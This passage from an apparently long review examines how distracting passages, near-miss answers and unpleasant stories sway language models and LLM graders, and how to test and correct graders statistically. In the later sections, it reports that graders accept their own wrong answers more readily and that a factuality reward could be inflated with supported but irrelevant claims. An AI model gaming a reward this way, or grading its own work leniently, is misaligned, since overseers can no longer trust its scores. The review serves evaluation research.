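Model size had no consistent effect. Replacing a neutral story with an unpleasant one lowered the performance of Gemma 3 1B more than that of Gemma 3 4B, but it affected the larger Llama more than the smaller one, and Qwen3 4B more than either of the smaller Qwen3 models. Gemma 3 270M's performance barely changed, but it was already choosing almost at random, so its performance could not drop much.

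In a second test, closer to grading, the models judged 500 everyday actions by other people. The average probability that Qwen3 4B gave to "It's wrong" was 11.9% without a story, 16.9% after a neutral one and 33.1% after an unpleasant one. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 29.0%, 35.5% and 32.8%, so reading a story made it slightly harsher, but an unpleasant story had no more effect than a neutral one. GPT-4.1 was also the steadiest model on the moral choices, but it comes from a different developer, so its lead can't be attributed to size.

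### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. On DistractionIF, reasoning lowered the scores of dense Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised the scores of all three Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which have 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters in total.

Su and colleagues attribute the benefit of reasoning to large size combined with the mixture-of-experts design. But the smallest of those three models is no larger than the biggest dense one, so total size can't explain why reasoning helped one and hurt the other. Differences in design or training are more likely explanations. Reasoning may hurt when it focuses on the distracting notes and the model starts to treat them as requirements.

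Reasoning clearly helped in a small part of the moral experiment. On 50 choices, an unpleasant story lowered Qwen3 4B's probability of the rule-following option from 95.5% to 88.0% without reasoning, but only from 99.4% to 98.2% with it. The story still affected the reasoning itself. In one case, the model wrote that an earlier experience with a roommate might have left the user in a bad mood. This test covers one small model, and reasoning also raised accuracy when there was no story.

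Asking an ordinary model to think step by step has less effect. When Hwang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B on translation, accuracy rose or fell by at most four points for each of the four kinds of short text.

Lee and colleagues' results with swapped reference answers were also mixed. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did much better than the ordinary one, but step-by-step prompting made GPT-4o override absurd references more often. Extra reasoning can help a model identify a passage as irrelevant, but it also gives the model more chances to use the passage. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and on what the distractor prompts it to do.

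### The same family on different tasks

The Qwen3 results are the best evidence on whether resistance carries over, because three of these studies tested models from that family. Larger Qwen3 models did better on LLMBar and worse on DistractionIF, while results on moral choices showed no steady trend with size. A developer who picked a larger model for its LLMBar score could therefore get one more easily distracted by stray notes. The settings and exact model sizes differed between studies, so the comparison is better evidence that the LLMBar and DistractionIF trends run in opposite directions than of how large the trade-off is.

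| Task | Models compared | Effect of the larger, newer or costlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between replies (LLMBar) | Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B | Better, mostly between 1.7B and 4B |
| Choosing between replies (LLMBar) | MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | No significant change |
| Checking claims without the source | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Almost none |
| Answering with irrelevant material | Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Larger loss, nearly equal final score |
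| Ignoring notes in a reference text | Qwen3, 0.6B to 235B | Worse |
| Rewriting or translating a task without doing it | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Better |
| Rewriting or translating a task without doing it | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Mostly worse |
| Moral choices after an unpleasant story | Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, each at two or three sizes | No consistent direction |

Comparisons within Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and the dense Qwen3 models come closest to isolating the effect of size, but developers may train models in the same family differently. In the DistractionIF comparison, this applies only to the dense models, since Qwen3-235B also has a different design. The MiniMax comparison is between different releases, and the remaining rows compare models from different developers or models whose sizes are not public.

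## How can a grader be tested for this weakness?

Few experiments so far isolate the effect of a hard negative on a grader. LLMBar's near misses differ from the right reply in length and polish as well as topic, and the wrong-source experiment used only unrelated material. A paired comparison, in which a grader judges the same item with and without one change, can isolate this effect.

### A paired test in six steps

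1. Collect right and wrong answers whose correct verdicts are known.
2. Make three versions of each item: one with a hard negative added, one with an unrelated passage of equal length added in the same place, and one with nothing added.
3. Check that neither addition changes the correct verdict.
4. Have the grader judge all three versions with the same prompt and settings.
5. Compare the verdicts item by item.
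6. Report false acceptances (on wrong answers) and false alarms (on right answers) separately.

The right and wrong answers in a test should look alike in surface features such as length. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the labels in five public test sets from such features alone, and their predictions matched 55% to 67% of the labels. A grader could therefore beat guessing on these sets without judging quality.

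A test's labels can also cover fewer errors than the grader is asked to find. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in the passages given to a RAG system. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Three graders then checked the system's answers against the original passages for any error. Some of the answers they flagged didn't contain the planted error, so these looked like false alarms. People reviewed 25 of these cases and found no genuine false alarms. Some answers contained a different error, some had the wrong label, and the rest were unclear.

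Step 3 is easy to get wrong because added text can change the correct grade. If the graded answer to the song question is "Smokey and the Bandit II", adding a sentence about Willie Nelson's tours leaves it wrong, but adding one that mentions *Honeysuckle Rose* might make it partly right. If the answer is "Honeysuckle Rose", adding the claim that the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II* introduces an error, so a grader that then fails the answer may be correct. A passage added to the source can also support a previously unsupported claim.

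People should check whether an edit changes the correct verdict, because a model may make the same mistakes as the grader. Chen and colleagues required at least 75% agreement among human annotators on this question. They also used separate model families to write the edits, verify them and grade the results.

The test should include both harmless edits and edits that reverse the correct verdict, such as replacing the right film title with a wrong one. Harmless edits alone aren't enough, because a grader can give stable verdicts by missing changes that matter. Chen and colleagues had seven graders decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When the pass mark was set so that 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same under harmless edits, the graders changed their verdict for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a suite of automated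 tests for graders, combines both kinds of edit.

### Counting the verdicts that change

In an invented example, a grader judges 400 wrong answers. It passes 40 with nothing added and 64 with a hard negative added.

| | Passes with hard negative | Fails with hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with nothing added | 34 | 6 |
| Fails with nothing added | 30 | 330 |

The false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 16%. McNemar's exact test shows whether chance could explain the rise. It ignores the 364 answers whose verdict stayed the same and looks only at the 36 that flipped. If the hard negative had no effect, the flips would come from randomness in the grader, and each would be equally likely to go in either direction. The test therefore treats them as 36 tosses of a fair coin and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6:

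p = 2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,6)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.00007

C(36,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 36 flips. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percentage points.

A grader sometimes changes its verdict even when the content stays the same. Judging the unchanged version twice shows how many changed verdicts to expect from noise. Developers often set a model's "temperature", which controls randomness in its output, to zero to make verdicts repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, this reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

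McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, but results for answers to the same question may be correlated. If they are, it is safer to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, much as Selvam and Ghosh did.

The small p-value shows that adding the passage changed the verdicts, but not that its topic was the reason. Any extra text might have had the same effect, so the test needs the unrelated passage, just as MUDDLE needed unrelated documents of similar length. Suppose the grader passes 61 wrong answers with the unrelated passage, and that 14 answers pass only with the hard negative and 11 only with the unrelated passage. McNemar's test on those 25 answers gives p = 0.69, so there is no sign that topic matters. If the grader instead passes 43 wrong answers with the unrelated passage, and 27 pass only with the hard negative and 6 only with the unrelated passage,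 then p is about 0.0003 and topic is the likely cause.

One unrelated passage may have peculiarities, so it is better to use several. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of bias in models' decisions, compares each targeted change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text.

A grader's verdicts on right answers need the same analysis, because an overall score can hide an imbalance between false acceptances and false rejections, as kappa did in relevance grading. For the three best graders that Laddha and colleagues tested, about 60% to 65% of errors were false acceptances.

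### What these errors do to a ranking

A benchmark score is often the share of a system's answers that a grader passes. Let a be the share of answers that are truly correct, s the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The false alarm rate is then 1 − s, and on average

observed score = a·s + (1 − a)·f

In another invented example, system A answers 70% of questions correctly and system B answers 60% correctly. The grader passes 95% of correct answers from both. It passes 10% of A's wrong answers but 30% of B's, because B's wrong answers are more plausible.

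| System | True accuracy | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% | 0.30 × 0.10 = 3.0% | 69.5% |
| B | 60% | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57.0% | 0.40 × 0.30 = 12.0% | 69.0% |

A's ten-point lead shrinks to half a point. With 1,000 answers from each system, chance would typically move the gap by about two points, so either system could come first. B would come first on average if its f were above about 0.31.

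False acceptance rates differ between systems. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and graded each other's solutions without reference answers. Graders caught fewer of the errors made by stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for steps in difficult mathematical solutions. This pattern would usually exaggerate the better system's lead instead of hiding it. If the two values of f were exchanged, A would score 75.5% and B 61%.

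A grader can also reverse a real ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The grader was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers, where s − f was 0.094, than in Qwen's, where it was 0.382. The study doesn't show whether topical closeness contributed to the reversal.

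Changing the grader is a useful check on a ranking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), 12 of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models held in every rerun of the main grader, but only 8 held with every grader.

### Correcting the score

If s and f are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

a = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

This correction comes from medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimating s and f from a sample of answers labelled by people. With the right values of s and f, the correction recovers 70% and 60% in the invented example. It assumes that the grader passes correct and wrong answers at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the test.

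Hard negatives can break that assumption. Suppose the grader passes 5% of obviously wrong answers but 55% of near misses. If near misses make up 10% of A's wrong answers and half of B's, the overall values of f are 0.10 and 0.30, as before. A developer who measured f only on obviously wrong answers would use 0.05 for both systems and adjust their scores to 71.7% and 71.1%. This would remove almost none of the distortion, which came from the difference in the systems' mix of errors, because the labelled sample didn't reflect that mix.

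Using one pair of error rates for two systems can make the comparison less accurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave a deficit of 0.2 points, but with a 95% interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The interval is wide because the formula divides by s − f, which was close to zero for Gemma. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the grader's verdicts, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between systems.

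*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to estimate a grader's error rates, for use when human labels are scarce. People and the grader both label a small sample of answers as acceptable or failed, and the grader alone labels a much larger one. The method then estimates three quantities together: the system's failure rate, the share of failures that the grader flags (1 − f), and the share of acceptable answers that it flags (1 − s). It chooses the values that make all the observed labels most likely, but keeps the two grader rates within bounds calculated from the small sample. For example, if people found 20 failures and the grader flagged 15 of them, the bounds on the share of failures flagged would be about 62% and 83%. More human labels would narrow this range.

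The method assumes that every answer either fails or doesn't, that the human labels are correct, and that both samples are independent draws from the same system's answers. Bounds based on easy items or on another system are therefore unsafe. If the bounds exclude the true rates, the estimate can be biased, and Shen and colleagues show that when the grader's rates are fixed at wrong values, more data doesn't remove the bias. When failures are rare, an error in the false alarm rate distorts the estimate most.

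In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. These reductions make the typical error up to about 5% and 16% smaller, respectively. Grouping by confidence depends on confidence being informative, and the small relevance graders described earlier were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

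All of these corrections need human labels, which people could instead use to check the system's answers directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for 56 pairings of an answering model and a grader on multiple-choice questions. Even under idealized assumptions, correcting the grader's score needed fewer labels than checking answers directly in only six pairings, and in no pairing on questions with images.

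A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness here. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its score would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time, so a grader that marked every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate.

### When a model scores the test

Many experiments on distractors are partly circular because they rely on a grader to score the results. MUDDLE used gpt-5.4-nano, a small model set to use minimal reasoning, as its scoring model. Suppose hard negatives lower a model's true accuracy from 76% to 70% and also make its wrong answers more plausible, so that the scoring model passes 10% of them instead of 5%. If it passes 95% of correct answers in both conditions, the measured scores are 73.4% and 69.5%, so the measured loss is about four points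 instead of six. Luo and colleagues gave the scoring model a reference answer and did not show it the distractors, which should limit this problem. People could check a sample of verdicts from each condition to see how much of it remains.

A small p-value does not rule out bias in the scorer. In the larger RAGTruth run by Kumar and colleagues, a model matched the grader's complaints to marked errors. By that model's matches, the grader found 173 errors only when it had the source and 25 only when it didn't, a split far too uneven to be chance. Under the stricter matching rule described earlier, the grader showed no such gain from having the source.

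They later paired the grader's complaints with errors from unrelated items, and the matching model wrongly accepted only 3 of 598 pairs. This rules out indiscriminate matching, though not subtler mistakes. They did not use a grader to score their revision experiments, because one that shared the first grader's errors would count those errors as improvements.

The risk may be greater when the same model writes and scores the answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each grader was and how convincing each model's errors were. In Selvam and Ghosh's RAG experiment, however, models caught planted errors in their own answers about as often as other models did (a difference of −0.5 percentage points, with an interval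 from −2.7 to 1.7). Graders in that experiment could check the answers against the original passages, which may explain why the results differ.

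## What makes models and graders more robust?

A developer can change a model's training, its instructions, the text it receives or how it divides up the work. Researchers have tested most of these changes on either answering or grading, but rarely on both. Few of the grading experiments include hard negatives, so many of them show whether a change makes graders more accurate in general, but not whether it protects them from misleading content.

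### Training models to answer despite distractors

Amiraz and colleagues trained models on the irrelevant passages that misled them most. Search alone doesn't find all of these. For about 48% of questions, other methods, such as having a language model write passages, produced a more distracting passage than a dense retriever with re-ranking did. The researchers therefore pooled the passages from all their methods and kept the most distracting ones.

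The researchers took 800 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each one five passages. For half the questions, one passage was relevant and four were highly distracting. For the other half, all five were distracting, but the model still had to learn to give the correct answer. Two comparison sets used the top five results of an ordinary search, one with re-ranking and one without. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) two Llama models on each set. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, using the better of the two ordinary sets for comparison.

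| Test questions | 3B model, ordinary passages | 3B model, hard distractors | 8B model, ordinary passages | 8B model, hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.7 | 42.8 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| PopQA | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| TriviaQA | 67.6 | 74.5 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| WebQA | 42.1 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 51.0 |

The largest gain was 7.6 points, for the smaller model on WebQA (the paper's abstract gives 7.5%). The larger model gained less than 3 points on three datasets and did slightly worse on the fourth.

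Most of the improvement came from questions for which no passage contained the answer. On Natural Questions, training on hard distractors raised the 8B model's accuracy on those questions from 21.0% to 32.0%. When a relevant passage was present, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 63.2% after training on re-ranked search results. The model seems to have learned mainly to disregard bad passages and answer from memory, which would be a problem in a system that should decline to answer when its documents don't contain the answer.

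The comparison also changes both the difficulty of the distractors and the share of examples with no relevant passage. Half of the hard training examples had no relevant passage. The published scores imply that only about 31% of the ordinary test examples from Natural Questions lacked one, and the ordinary training sets were probably similar. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra practice at answering without a relevant passage rather than from harder distractors.

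RetRobust (Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used milder distractors. According to Amiraz and colleagues, it samples irrelevant passages from the top search results instead of picking the most misleading ones. Its training examples pair these passages with correct answers but don't explain which passages are useless, according to *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026). A later method, InstructRAG, adds written explanations of how the answer follows from the documents.

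Jin and colleagues trained models with and without such explanations, using far more passages per question. They fine-tuned three models on four datasets with passages from the retriever e5, then tested them on nine others. The fine-tuned models beat the standard chat versions on all nine, and their accuracy generally held up better as the number of passages grew. Training the models to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering raised accuracy further, but also made every output longer.

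Jin and colleagues did not train a version on random passages, so their results can't show that hard negatives in particular caused the improvement. They did find that the retriever used in training affects how well a model adapts to other retrievers. A model trained on e5's passages adapted better to BGE, while one trained on BM25's passages adapted better to Contriever. Training on a mixture of e5 and BM25 passages worked best overall. A developer who changes search engines may therefore lose some of the benefit of earlier training.

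### When fine-tuning backfires

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually made models less robust. They tested models on 11 datasets covering areas such as question answering, reasoning, social bias and the use of software tools, and had a language model write a hard negative for each question. They trained three reasoning models on separate examples, many of which included distractors, helpful hints or both. The table shows average scores on the test questions with hard negatives.

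| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer and the evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For the last row, the model also earned a reward when a marked part of its output copied or paraphrased the useful information. This raised the average by about two points over rewarding the answer alone.

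The DeepSeek model's apparent gain from ordinary fine-tuning is mostly an effect of the averaging method. The average scores are harmonic means, which one very low result can dominate, and the model scored 0.8 on one tool-use dataset before fine-tuning. Without that dataset, the average was 20.3 before fine-tuning and 20.4 after. Reinforcement learning still improved the average with that dataset excluded, to 34.4 when the model was also rewarded for its evidence.

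Lee and colleagues blame the losses on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier skills. A wider range of test tasks can't fully explain why Amiraz and colleagues got the opposite result, because fine-tuning also hurt Qwen3-4B on questions about supplied documents. On one such dataset, its score with hard negatives fell from 33.1 to 13.1. Another possible reason, which neither study tests, is that fine-tuning disrupted the lengthy reasoning of the models Lee and colleagues started with.

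The rewards in these experiments came from a grader, gpt-oss-20b, which could itself be misled. If it mistook a distractor for the useful information, it would reward the model for being distracted. The grader had a reference copy of the useful information, which should make such mistakes less common.

### Training graders

The evidence that similar training protects graders is less direct. The reward model that scored 98.4% on *RewardBench 2*'s near misses was trained, so a trained grader can resist them, but it is unclear which part of the training was responsible. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on added examples made graders more robust to answers with almost no content. However, rejecting such answers is a different skill from rejecting a detailed answer to a related but different question.

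### Filtering and reordering retrieved passages

A filter removes passages before the answering model reads them, so the model needs no retraining. Gao and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that an imperfect filter may help mainly by shortening the prompt.

*TRIO* (2026) uses a separate component to judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before another component answers. In one test, passages ranked around 1,000th replaced three of the top five. The 8-billion-parameter version of TRIO then matched the accepted answer exactly on 13.5% of questions from the dataset MuSiQue and 40.0% from Bamboogle, compared with 10.7% and 26.4% for a competing system, DRAG. But passages ranked that low are closer to unrelated distractors than to hard negatives. Replacing the top results can also remove the evidence, so the test partly measures how well a system handles missing information.

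Language models used to clean up a prompt can be distracted too. Lee and colleagues tried three methods that refine prompts or organize information into notes, and none noticeably improved robustness. The methods often removed only some of the distracting text and sometimes discarded information the model needed. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) instead proposes filtering to make models decline more reliably.

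Jin and colleagues also tried reordering the passages, since models tend to neglect the middle of a long prompt. Their method puts the highest-ranked passages at the two ends, so five passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This improved accuracy when there were many passages but made almost no difference when there were few. Reordering takes almost no extra work, but it relies on the retriever's ranking, which often puts the worst distractors near the top.

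### Better instructions for graders

Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that instructions to a grader could greatly improve its accuracy on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, where the wrong reply answers a similar instruction. They added general rules to GPT-4's prompt, such as prioritizing whether a reply carries out the instruction, and then combined these rules with other techniques. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on Neighbor and on GPTOut, where the wrong reply addresses the real instruction but is unhelpful or incorrect.

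| Prompt | Neighbor | GPTOut |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2 | 76.6 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Rules and a discussion between several graders | 82.5 | 68.1 |
| Rules and a self-written reference | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| Rules, self-written criteria and a self-written reference | 85.4 | 72.3 |

The rules alone account for about two thirds of the improvement on Neighbor, and they add only a few lines to the prompt. They also raised accuracy on LLMBar's ordinary pairs from 93.5% to 95.5%.

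To use self-written criteria, GPT-4 first listed what a good reply to the particular instruction should do. For the earlier thank-you note, it might list being one sentence long and thanking someone for a birthday present. The paragraph of advice fails both. Such criteria are less useful on GPTOut, where the wrong reply may have the right form and subject. GPT-4's score there fell by 4.3 points with the prompt that worked best on Neighbor, but that is only about two of 47 pairs.

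Step-by-step reasoning lowered the Neighbor score by 3.7 points compared with the rules alone. This fits Jeong and colleagues' observation that graders often described a reply's flaw correctly and then chose that reply anyway. A longer explanation doesn't necessarily make the grader give the flaw more weight.

A reference answer written by the grader can repeat the grader's mistakes, and writing both criteria and a reference takes two extra outputs per comparison. Some recent graders already do better on LLMBar than GPT-4 did with the best of these prompts, so rules may help them less.

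Prompting helped less with answering questions. Lee and colleagues used a prompt designed to help models find and reason over relevant documents in a large collection. With hard negatives present, the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6 to 25.0 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 41.6 to 42.2.

### Changing how the grader sees the source

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a grader needs the whole source. For each claim in 166 answers from RAGTruth, they found the three nearest sentences in the source, which together made up 11% of it. They also tried numbering all the sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for each complaint.

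| Source shown to the grader | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Nearest 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Whole source, numbered, citations required | About 92.2% | 2.88 |

(The false-alarm counts are lower than in the wrong-source experiment partly because this grader also received the question and a list of requirements.)

The short excerpt kept 98% of the grader's ability to find errors but caused slightly more false alarms, so it missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Showing the grader only the text outside the excerpt nearly tripled false alarms.

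This method could have trouble with hard negatives, because the nearest sentences may not contain the right evidence. If a source has nearly identical figures for two quarters, the nearest sentences might be about the wrong quarter. Kumar and colleagues didn't test such sources.

Requiring citations reduced false alarms by 14% and lowered the share of errors found by only half a percentage point. The requirement may discourage complaints that have no basis in the source. It could also make invented details harder to report, since the source may have no sentence about them to cite.

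The researchers tested combinations of the source, the question and the list of requirements, which set out what counted as an error, then calculated how much each contributed on average. The source accounted for the entire 32-percentage-point rise in errors found. The list removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, more than any other addition, while the question improved neither measure. The researchers ran this analysis after a prediction about a larger set of factors had failed, so it needs repeating on new data.

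Several other plausible ideas made grading worse:

- Having the grader restate the source before judging lowered accuracy on summaries from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.
- On instruction following, a list of 25 error types helped the grader find 7.7 percentage points more errors but raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.
- Checking an answer for contradictions with itself, without the source, cut the share of errors found from 65% to 30%. Many wrong answers are perfectly consistent with themselves.

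The restatement test and the tests of how to present the source were each run once, with one grader, so small differences in their results could be due to chance.

### Using an entailment model instead

An entailment model judges whether one statement follows from another text but doesn't write text. Kumar and colleagues used a small one to compare each claim in an answer with sentences in the source. Software then combined the results into a graph linking claims, evidence and requirements, and reported an error wherever the links formed certain patterns, such as a claim that conflicts with the evidence.

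On 390 RAGTruth answers, this system found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for the language-model grader. It raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with the grader's 7.5. It did better than the grader on text written from structured data but worse on question answering.

The graph was essential, because a simpler method that used the same entailment model to compare claims and sentences in pairs found only 64% of errors. The model was almost equally confident that the source supported claims with errors (a median score of 0.986) and claims without them (0.995). This may be because a claim with one wrong detail still closely resembles its source, which would make it difficult for the same reason as a hard negative.

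The system fails when an answer paraphrases its source, often treating reworded statements as unsupported. On 200 pairs of good and bad summaries, it flagged 96% of the bad ones but also 92% of the good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Giving the language-model grader the graph as text didn't combine the strengths of both methods. The grader found 97.9% of errors but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the ordinary source.

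### One rubric or many separate checks?

Besides choosing between single scores and direct comparisons, a developer must decide whether to ask for the whole grade at once or in parts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared a single rubric with more complex methods in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026). They used five models and four kinds of work that experts had already scored.

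For school essays and responses to harmful requests, a model broke the rubric into weighted criteria. For biology answers and logs of agents ordering DNA, the grader made a separate yes-or-no decision on each rubric item, and software added up the results. The table shows the average distance between the grader's scores and the experts', adjusted for the length of each scale, so lower is better.

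| Work graded | GPT-4.1, one rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Agents' logs | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

The single rubric usually did best. The main exception was biology, where item-by-item grading helped all three smaller models and hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, the margins of error are wide, and only Haiku's improvement is large compared with them. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble handling many criteria at once.

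Their headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single-rubric graders with weaker models that also used a single rubric. It therefore mostly shows the benefit of a better model, not of simplicity. The table above gives the relevant comparison for simplicity.

The other two complex methods used software or another model to rewrite the grading prompt, and some of their failures seem to come from broken prompts. With one of these methods, four different models had exactly the same error on the agents' logs, 0.188. Models judging each log individually would be unlikely to match so exactly, so the prompt probably led them all to give much the same score every time. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a better-designed complex method could beat a single rubric. It also added no distractors to the work being graded.

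Other experiments give more support to splitting. Li and colleagues found that checking one criterion at a time uncovered more faults in long dialogues, but it also produced false alarms. In *RubricAtlas*, unrelated padding didn't detectably sway graders that selected passages and made separate yes-or-no checks. That study had no single-rubric version for comparison, so the separate checks may not be the reason.

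Grading against a fixed checklist also makes padding less effective, because extra material gets no credit unless the grader mistakes it for a listed item. A system that splits an answer into claims and counts the supported ones can reward filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this problem in a training reward, which rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims because the part meant to measure relevance contributed little. Under such a reward, a reply to the song question could score higher by adding true sentences about Willie Nelson's career.

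### Acting on fewer complaints

A developer can also limit the damage after grading by having the model act only on the grader's most severe complaint. In one of the revision experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the grader hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements met fell by 3.8 percentage points when the models did this, compared with 10.1 points when they acted on all the complaints.

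When a grader had seen the instructions, it didn't help to act only on the errors it reported in both of two formats. After three rounds, the responses met 89.3% of requirements, compared with 89.9% when the models were simply told to revise.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Tested on | Gain | Cost | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hard distractors | Answering | Up to 7.6 points over ordinary retrieval training | Finding distractors and retraining | Slightly lower accuracy for the 8B model when a relevant passage was present |
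| Reinforcement learning with a reward for evidence | Answering | 2.8 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 8.8 for Qwen3-4B, with hard negatives | Retraining, labelled evidence and a grader | A misled grader could reward distraction |
| Separate check that passages are sufficient | Answering | 13.5% against 10.7% for a competing system on MuSiQue | An extra component | Tested with very low-ranked passages |
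| Reordering passages | Answering | Higher accuracy with many passages | Almost none | Little effect with few passages |
| Explicit rules | Grading | 64.2% to 78.7% on Neighbor pairs | A few lines in the prompt | Tested on near misses with older models |
| Rules, self-written criteria and reference | Grading | 64.2% to 85.4% on Neighbor pairs | Two extra outputs per comparison | 76.6% to 72.3% on GPTOut |
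| Nearest 11% of the source | Grading | A much shorter source, with 98% of error detection kept | Selecting sentences | False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 |
| Numbered sentences and citations | Grading | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 | A citation for each complaint | Half a point fewer errors found |
| Entailment model with a graph | Grading | False alarms fell from 7.5 to 5.6, with similar detection | Building the graph | Flagged 92% of good summaries |
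| Splitting a rubric into items | Grading | Error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on biology | A separate call for each item | Larger errors for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o |
| Acting only on the most severe complaint | Revision after grading | Loss fell from 10.1 to 3.8 points | Some valid complaints ignored | Revised answers were still worse than the originals |
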